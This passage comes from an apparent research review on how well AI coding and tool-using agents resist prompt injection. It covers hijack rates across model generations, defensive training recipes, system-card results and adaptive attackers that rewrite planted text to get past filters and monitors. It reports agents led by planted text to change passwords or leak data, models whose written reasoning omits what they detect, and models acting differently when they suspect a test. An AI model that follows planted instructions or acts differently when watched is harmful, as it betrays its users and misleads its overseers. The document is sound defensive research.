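Resistance improved between generations at both companies, although the OpenAI gain comes from four tasks and could be due to chance. The resistance figures may also be slightly too high, because the scoring did not catch secrets in tool output. Inspect Evals has since corrected this.

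Across the four larger models, the agents resisted 119 of 140 planted instructions but flagged only one. Explicit refusals were similarly rare in INFUSE, at no more than 1%. Inspect Evals concludes that GPT-4.1 resists "by ignoring, not by recognizing", but the results can't establish that. An agent asked to fix a bug could judge a comment irrelevant or suspicious and carry on without mentioning it, and the test would record silence in either case.

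There is also direct evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what the model has detected. Dong and colleagues' probes often detected an attack in a model's internal state when its reasoning didn't mention any risk. Jia and colleagues describe a run in which the first half of the reasoning never mentioned the planted text or a password. The agent then changed the user's password as the attacker wanted, and it did so again in all four reruns from that halfway point. If planted text can make a model comply without appearing in its reasoning, an unwritten suspicion of that text might also make a model resist. Newer models' written reasoning may be an even less reliable guide. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

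An agent that ignores a planted instruction without comment hasn't necessarily recognised it as an attack. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all 15 instructions planted in README and configuration files, but only 4 of 10 in code comments and 5 of 10 in bug reports. Inspect Evals suggests that agents have to read text more carefully when it is closer to the task, so Sonnet 4 may have resisted some of the instructions in README and configuration files because it paid little attention to those files. GPT-4o-mini resisted as often as GPT-4o but completed far fewer tasks, so its resistance is also unlikely to have come from good judgement.

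An agent that discusses planted text may still obey it. In banking cases where the attack sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, Jia and colleagues found that agents discussed the planted instruction in most of the hijacked runs, compared with nearly half of the runs where they resisted. An agent may write about an instruction because it plans to carry it out. In *Beyond the Payload*, some agents raised the alarm only after the hidden code had run.

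Explicit warnings still help the person whose project is under attack. If the library volunteer's agent ignores a malicious comment without telling anyone, the comment stays in the file, and the next agent to read it may obey it.

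## Is it capability or defensive training that lowers hijack rates?

The evidence is strongest for defensive training. When researchers trained existing models to ignore planted text, attack success rates on AgentDojo fell by three-quarters or more, and the models' other abilities mostly changed little. There is no comparable evidence that capability alone lowers the rate, and among some undefended models, the more capable ones were easier to hijack.

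Comparing one release with the next can't show whether capability or defensive training lowers hijack rates, because developers usually improve both together. The low rates of the Claude models in the Arena competition and the gains between generations in CodeIPI could therefore come from either or both.

### Two changes at once

Suppose attackers hijack an agent in 20% of attempts. Its successor understands planted text better and makes fewer mistakes with its tools, which by itself would double the rate to 40%. But the developer has also trained the successor against attacks, which cuts the rate by 95%, to 2%. Anyone comparing the two releases would see a tenfold drop and might wrongly credit the added capability.

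A simple model of the problem is

logit(attack success rate) = *a* + *bC* + *dD* + *iCD*,

where *C* is capability and *D* is the amount of defensive training. The coefficient *b* is the effect of capability on an undefended model, *d* is the effect of defensive training, and *i* says whether capable models gain more from that training than weak ones do. If every release raises *C* and *D* together, many combinations of the three coefficients fit the same falling rate, including some in which *b* is positive.

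In the ideal experiment, a developer would train models of several sizes on the same data with the same recipe, make two copies of each, and give only one copy defensive training. The developer would then run the same attacks on every copy in the same harness. The undefended copies would give *b*, the gap between the two copies would give *d*, and any change in that gap with size would give *i*. Howe and colleagues did something close to this with small classifiers, but repeating it with leading coding agents would be very expensive.

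### Three undefended Llama models

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) came closest to running this experiment on models that can act as agents. They lacked the resources to train models of several sizes from scratch, so they used three Llama models that Meta had already released and assumed Meta had trained them in similar ways. From weakest to strongest at following instructions, the models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. The strongest had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark in the comparison, and defensive training lowered the rate for all three.

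This is only weak evidence that *b* is positive, because it comes from three models in one family, and the two strongest are the same size. The difference between those two must come from how Meta trained them, which the comparison assumes is roughly constant. "Undefended" also means only that the researchers added no defence of their own.

The evidence on defensive training is much better, because Chen and colleagues tested the same models before and after it. The training works as follows:

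1. They take an ordinary task that consists of an instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
2. They insert the instruction from an unrelated task into the data, for example a question about the history of yoga.
3. The original model answers the clean task, which gives the good answer. It also answers the inserted question by itself, which gives the bad answer.
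4. Training on the mixed input makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

The fourth step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, it minimises

loss = −ln σ(β(*G* − *B*)).

*G* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good answer has become since training began, and *B* is the same for the bad answer. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, here 0.1, controls how far the model can drift from its starting point. Before training, *G* and *B* are both zero, so the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as *G* increases relative to *B*.

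The harness must also put all outside text into a separate input role, so the model can learn to ignore instructions there and obey them elsewhere. The training set had 19,157 examples, none of them about agents, and training the 70-billion-parameter model took seven hours on eight processors.

The results of this recipe depended heavily on where the inserted instruction went in the data. An earlier version, SecAlign, always put it at the end. When Chen and colleagues kept that placement for Llama 3.3 70B, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo is often the user's request. No attack succeeded, but the model completed only 15.5% of the users' tasks. When they put about half of the insertions at the beginning, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and 1.9% of attacks succeeded.

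The next table shows AgentDojo results before and after the full recipe for four models, in order of their original utility.

| Model | Utility, before | Utility, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.3% | 42.3% | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 56.7% | 54.6% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 84.5% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 89.7% | 87.6% | 26.7% | 2.2% |

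Before defensive training, the more useful agents were easier to hijack. Greater skill at carrying out attacks explains only part of this. Dividing attack success by utility is a crude correction for that skill, and it reduced the trend in AgentDojo's original results. Here, the ratio still rises from 0.08 for Qwen3 4B to 0.30 for Qwen3.6 27B. After training, it is about 0.02 for all four models. The models ranked differently before training on some other benchmarks, so results from four models aren't enough to establish a general trend. But the drop after training appeared on every benchmark Chen and colleagues report for these models.

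Llama 3.3 70B's large gain in utility is an exception that the researchers could not fully explain. The original model often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck repeating the same call, and the training happened to fix both problems.

One test suggests that the more capable models did not gain more from defensive training. An automated attack with full access to each model's internals searched for a string of characters that would make the model print a particular word. Training reduced the attack's success rate from 87.0% to 20.7% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 98.1% to 47.1% on Llama 3.3 70B, which left the larger model more than twice as vulnerable. As with Perez and Ribeiro's printed phrases, the difference probably reflects how readily each model follows instructions more than how skilled it is. The comparison is also imperfect, because Meta had trained the two models differently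 and the defensive training used slightly different settings for each.

Another of their experiments makes the distinction between capability and defence less clear. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite 804 one-sentence instructions more concisely. The original model produced a correct rewrite only 19.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% after defensive training. Treating an instruction as text to work on is a useful ability, and the original model mostly lacked it. The change didn't show up in general benchmarks, with MMLU-Pro scores of 67.7% before and 67.6% after. So defensive training can improve what an ordinary user would call capability without affecting the usual measures of it.

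This kind of training helps only if the harness can identify which text to distrust. Chen and colleagues say it can't protect an agent that has to work out for itself which parts of its input to follow. A coding agent has to do this when it reads a skill file or a contributor guide.

### Google's experience with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. Google had run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models' general abilities improved dramatically over that time, but their resistance to planted text didn't improve as much. Occasionally, a model that was better at following instructions was easier to attack.

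Google therefore trained Gemini 2.5 against attacks. The researchers generated a wide range of conversations in which the model used tools and had access to private information. They then used automated attacks to produce thousands of planted texts that made the model leak that information. To get examples of good responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the attack. They fine-tuned the model on these examples and also used reinforcement learning.

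The study compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each test, the user asked for a summary of an email or a calendar invitation, and planted text was meant to make the model send out the user's passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Two of the attack methods, TAP and Actor Critic, used ordinary language, while Beam Search added random-looking characters.

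| Attack method | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. The attacks in this table were new and developed against each model. The improvement looked larger with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

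Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably helps explain why the rate fell less for attacks in ordinary language. That would fit the pattern in the table, since attacks made of random characters don't exploit the model's comprehension. But the same pattern could appear even if capability did no harm, because there are far more ways to write a persuasive message than any training set can cover. Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in both capability and defensive training, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

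For the same reason, it is uncertain how much, if at all, the defensive training reduced the model's ability. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss, and at launch the trained model matched other leading models on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare models' answers. This shows that a defended model can be competitive. To measure any loss directly, Google would have to compare the model with a copy of Gemini 2.5 that had gone through everything except the defensive training.

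One of their results does separate the effect of a defence from the choice of model. They put a warning against revealing private information at the end of the prompt, after the planted text, and developed new TAP attacks for the calendar tool. With the warning, the success rate fell from 100% to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Here, a warning of a sentence or two made far more difference than a new model generation and its defensive training combined. However, the warning can get in the way when users want an agent to share private information with someone they trust.

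### Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic publishes prompt injection scores for most new models, which makes its system cards the longest public series from one developer. To test coding agents, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then runs it on newer models with 200 attempts at each scenario. The table combines results from Anthropic's June and September 2026 system cards. All the models had reasoning on, and none had the safeguards Anthropic adds specifically against prompt injection.

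| Model | Card | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | 12.71% | 36 of 40 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | June | 0.0% | 0 of 40 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | September | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% |
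| Claude Fable 5 | September | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% |

The series can't be extended back to Opus 4.5 because the February and June rounds appear to have used different attackers. Gray Swan trained the June attacker partly on Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the February models. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored below 1% in February. The June attacker's training also makes Sonnet 4.6 look worse than the models around it. The series doesn't reach Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, after both rounds.

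Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but attacks succeeded in 0.45% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 9.70% on Fable 5. This is because Fable has a classifier that blocks risky cybersecurity requests and passes them to the older Opus 4.8, which resists hijacking less well. The coding scenarios set off the classifier constantly, so Opus 4.8 produced 99% of the valid responses in Fable 5's test and 95% in Fable 5.1's. A safeguard against dishonest users therefore made the product easier to hijack through planted text.

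So the Fable scores are mostly scores for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the few hundred requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered against the stronger attacker. These results are encouraging, but the test was not fair because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most dangerous.

The June results avoid this problem, since Anthropic ran them without the classifiers. In that card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained, yet in coding it did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic doesn't expect that gap to matter against real attackers. The gap in browser use is large: attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 5.9% on Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 did better than Mythos Preview on an older set of attacks from Gray Swan's first public competition. An attacker with 100 attempts had a 4.8% chance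 of success against Mythos 5, 6.1% against Mythos Preview and 9.6% against Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 provide a second case. Opus 5 is the more capable model, but attacks in coding succeeded about nine times as often against it. With the stronger attacker, the gap widened to 91% for Opus 5 and 19% for Sonnet 5. Some of the failures counted against Opus 5 came from Opus 4.8, which produced 57% of the valid responses in the original test. That can't easily explain the result with the stronger attacker, because Opus 4.8 would have had to handle nearly 90% of the attempts and fail every time for Opus 5 itself to have been as robust as Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also did better in browser use, with an attack success rate of 0.28% compared with 2.09% for Opus 5. Opus 5 did better in computer use, with 0.18% compared with 2.25%, although that test had only 14 scenarios.

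These reversals are evidence against the idea that capability alone determines how well a model resists hijacking. If it did, the models would rank in the same order in coding and computer use, and across different sets of attacks. We can't tell from the scores whether capability helps or hurts a little, because each model also had its own safety training. Anthropic could answer that question by publishing each model's scores before and after its defensive training.

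A third possible reason for improving scores is that models may behave more carefully when they suspect a test than they would in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own analysis, which found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of behavioural audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Those audits were not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. If it makes models more cautious and keeps growing, scores could improve without any gain in security.

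### Comparing laboratories

The September card also compares Claude with other companies' models on attacks that Gray Swan selected from its more recent public competitions. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Among the other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks written for a particular model tend to work better on it.

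The card has no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 series or Google's Gemini 4, so the comparison doesn't cover the newest generation. The September results also aren't a continuation of the July results, because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark and started testing with its misuse classifiers on. These changes more than doubled Opus 5's rate, from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September.

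The gaps between companies are too large and uneven for capability to be a likely explanation, but they don't identify the cause. Chen and colleagues provide a more useful comparison, because they ran several commercial models on both AgentDojo and SEP, a set of 9,160 text tasks. Each SEP attack plants an unrelated instruction in a passage and succeeds if any of six versions makes the model follow that instruction.

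| Model | GPQA Diamond | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.1% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% | 27.9% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.0% | 2.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 50.0% | 14.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, defended | 48.0% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

The attack success rate in AgentDojo fell about 100-fold from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the rate in SEP rose. Gemini 3 Pro also did far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in AgentDojo, but hardly better in SEP. If more capable models resisted attacks because they were generally better at distinguishing the user's instructions from other people's, both rates should have fallen. Training aimed at agents, or hidden safeguards around the companies' products, would explain the pattern more easily.

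Another explanation is that capable models have learned which instructions matter. SEP's planted instructions call only for some extra text, so a model might recognise one as foreign and follow it anyway because it seems harmless. That would be good judgement, and the table can't rule it out.

The defended Llama model's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that resistance depends on capability. It scored 48.0% on GPQA Diamond, about half of Gemini 3 Pro's 91.0%, but the two had similar attack success rates in AgentDojo, and the Llama model did much better in SEP. A few hours of defensive training gave a much weaker model about the same resistance to these prepared attacks as one of the strongest models then available.

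## Do low hijack rates survive an attacker who adapts?

Low hijack rates often rise when an attacker can revise failed attacks. Several defences that had stopped nearly every attack in a fixed set failed more than 90% of the time against attacks revised to beat them. The most robust recent models do better against such attacks, but a model that resists one adaptive attacker may still be hijacked by a stronger one.

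### Why fixed attacks flatter newer models

A static test runs the same prepared attacks on every model. This favours newer models, because their developers may have trained them on those attacks or similar ones. People also usually develop the attacks against older models, so a newer model can score better just because the attacks are out of date. When Google tested Gemini 2.5, attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 18% of the time, but new ones averaged 42%.

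A real attacker can change an attack that fails. Someone who wants the library volunteer's passwords can run the same agent on his own computer, try different comments and publish only one that works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and planted text. In their original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the 12 was Meta-SecAlign, the defensive training that had worked so well on Llama models. Tailored attacks raised the success rate against it from 5% to 96%.

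These attackers had advantages that most real ones lack. According to *AutoDojo*, they knew exactly which defence they faced and had ample resources, so the results show that the defences can be broken, but not that a typical attacker would break them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), however, attackers who could only observe what the agent did still succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, even with defences that had done well in static tests, including Meta-SecAlign. Defensive training clearly lowers the success rate of prepared attacks, but tests using only those attacks overstate how well it protects against a determined attacker.

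### Repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.6

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, assumes that each of the *k* attempts has the same independent chance *p* of success. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lets readers check this assumption because it gives success rates for one attempt and for an attacker who can refine an attack over 200 attempts. The table shows results with reasoning on and without additional safeguards. The prediction comes from putting the single-attempt rate into the formula.

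| Model and setting | One attempt | 200 attempts, predicted | 200 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use | 28.0% | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding | 18.3% | Almost 100% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 45% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |

The formula predicts too much success because it assumes that every scenario is equally easy to attack. The computer-use percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, in which the attacker would have succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 11 and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other three. If each attempt had a 22.7% chance of success in those 11 scenarios and no chance in the other three, the average success rate per attempt would be 17.8%, and 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly succeed at least once in exactly 11 of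 the 14, or 78.6%.

A scenario that survives 200 attempts may still be vulnerable. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, all 200 would fail about 37% of the time.

How releases compare can depend on the number of attempts an attacker gets. In computer use, a single attempt was much less likely to work on Opus 4.6 than on Opus 4.5, but with 200 attempts the attacker succeeded in the same share of scenarios on both. The newer model would mainly have stopped attackers who gave up early. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the rates for Opus 4.6 to 9.7% for one attempt and 57.1% for 200.

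Opus 4.6 also resisted repeated attacks better than Opus 4.5 in browser use. An attacker given ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios succeeded at least once in 18.77% of them against Opus 4.5 and in 2.06% against Opus 4.6.

The coding result is the most impressive, since no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts, with reasoning on or off. But a score of zero depends on the attacker as well as the model. Opus 4.5 had scored 0% with reasoning on in an earlier version of the computer-use test. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker for Anthropic, and using it against the same model produced the 28.0% and 78.6% in the table.

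*RAISED* (2026), a paper on defensive training, reports that an automated attacker found nothing that worked against the defended model. But the search had received no useful signal about how to improve, so the paper doesn't count the attacker's failure as evidence that the model resists adaptive attacks.

Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that its computer-use attacker was optimised against Claude and that the agent could always find the planted text. The company expects lower rates in real use, where tasks are more complicated and attackers have fewer advantages.

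### Revising attacks to get past a filter

*AutoDojo* measures what a less well-equipped attacker can do. A language model rewrites the planted text over six rounds, and its only feedback is how often each version worked. The test covers banking, workplace chat and travel tasks from AgentDojo, and a second set of tasks that includes work on GitHub.

The PIGuard filter, which removes suspicious sentences, stopped every static attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the strongest model in the study. With the filter in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% of the time on banking tasks. Both rates are higher than the static attack's success rate without a filter.

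The next table shows the same comparison for five other models on AgentDojo tasks.

| Model | Static, no filter | Adaptive, no filter | Static, PIGuard | Adaptive, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

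The static test was misleading about the filter, but without the filter it ranked the five models in the same order as the adaptive test. Claude Haiku 4.5 remained very hard to hijack. The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the static one because *AutoDojo* only counts newly written attacks, whereas a real attacker could also use the static attacks when they worked better. The adaptive attack was also limited to six rounds, though doubling that limit raised the success rate against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%.

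How precisely the user describes the task also matters. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases based on four tasks, but the difference makes sense. If the user asks an agent to work through a to-do list, planted text can pass as another item and doesn't need to look like a command. Programmers make similarly open-ended requests when they ask a coding agent to deal with all the open bug reports.

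The defences that held up best restrict what the agent can do, so they depend less on recognising an attack. CaMeL and ROPE both track where the information in a tool call came from and can, for example, block a payment if the account number came from an untrusted document. Adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 0.0% of the time with CaMeL and 4.4% with ROPE. CaMeL reduced utility from 66.7% to 26.3%, while ROPE reduced it only to 59.6%.

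### Do better attackers keep pace with better targets?

Attackers can use better models too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examined how much this helps them by using several models as automated attackers against seven targets in 100 scenarios. It measured an attacker's effort by the number of queries to the target, up to 320 per scenario, and did not report what the attacks cost in money.

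The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded. All the targets had reasoning on, and the attacker couldn't see it.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
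| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Argon was both the strongest attacker and the most robust target. But the three open models at the bottom were easy to hijack, even though Kurakin and colleagues note that they do well on standard capability benchmarks. So the adaptive results don't show that capability alone protects a model either.

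These rates measure how often a model follows instructions from the wrong source, not how often it would cause serious harm. The attacker's goal was always a tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task, and most of these calls were harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals so that a model's knowledge of security wouldn't help it. A model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse to send out a password, but an attacker can sometimes combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful action. Google had also turned off the separate defences that normally protect Gemini.

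When each Gemini model attacked itself with up to 150 queries, the success rate was 83% for 3.6 Flash, 18% for 3.7 Flash, 27% for 3.8 Flash and 13% for Argon. Targets therefore improved more than attackers over the whole series, mostly between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The median curve from the jailbreak experiments that paired attackers and targets of different capability would have predicted a constant 31%. Defensive training may explain the difference, since Google works on Gemini's resistance to planted text as well as its general abilities.

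Models already in use don't get this benefit. When the attacker changed from 3.8 Flash to Argon, the success rate against 3.8 Flash rose from 27% to 66%. So a low hijack rate at release can become outdated when a better attacker appears.

For now, attackers who rely on open models are at a disadvantage against Argon, the most robust target. With 150 queries, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in only about 3% of scenarios, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never succeeded. The disadvantage may shrink as open models improve. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that models that are better at planting text are also better at other kinds of hacking, but they compared only five attackers, and Argon scored far above the others on the hacking benchmark they used.

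Developers can also use strong attackers to improve their defences before anyone else has access to those attackers. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against defending ones. The attacker was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, and direct prompt injections succeeded one-sixth as often against GPT-5.6 as against OpenAI's best production model four months earlier.

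OpenAI hopes that repeating this process will let its defences keep pace with attackers. But the process can only protect against the kinds of attack that the automated attacker, GPT-Red, learns to find, or similar ones. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that take several turns.

### Commissioned tests and outside researchers

An outside test of GPT-5.6 was less encouraging. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 planted-text scenarios ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of runs when the model had full access to the machine, and in 5.83% when Codex automatically reviewed risky actions. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode.

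Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product against a competitor's, but did not see the scenarios beforehand. A bigger limitation is that the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. The test therefore shows how well these attacks transfer to other models, not what an attacker could achieve by adapting to those models. It also shows little about auto mode, because the average success rate against the Claude models was only 0.09% without it.

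Other tests that Anthropic reports did find failures in auto mode. Its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught only 13.6% themselves. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The improvement carried over to some of these attacks that Anthropic never saw. Among those, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the original version had missed and missed about 2% of those that the original had caught.

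In a blog post about the change to auto mode (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed it as better than asking people to approve every action, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Later that month, an outside researcher got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode, the configuration in which no attack had succeeded in the commissioned test. The researcher reported that the attack worked 80% of the time, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026). Willison later added a correction saying that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from a website.

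The two results are therefore compatible. Trajectory Labs tested whether planted instructions could hijack the agent, while the outside researcher found a way to exploit the agent's working environment. The poisoned test files in *Beyond the Payload* were similarly dangerous because the agent could run the hidden code while following only the user's instructions. Better resistance to planted instructions wouldn't necessarily stop such attacks. Willison recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no login keys, which limits the damage even when the agent is fooled.
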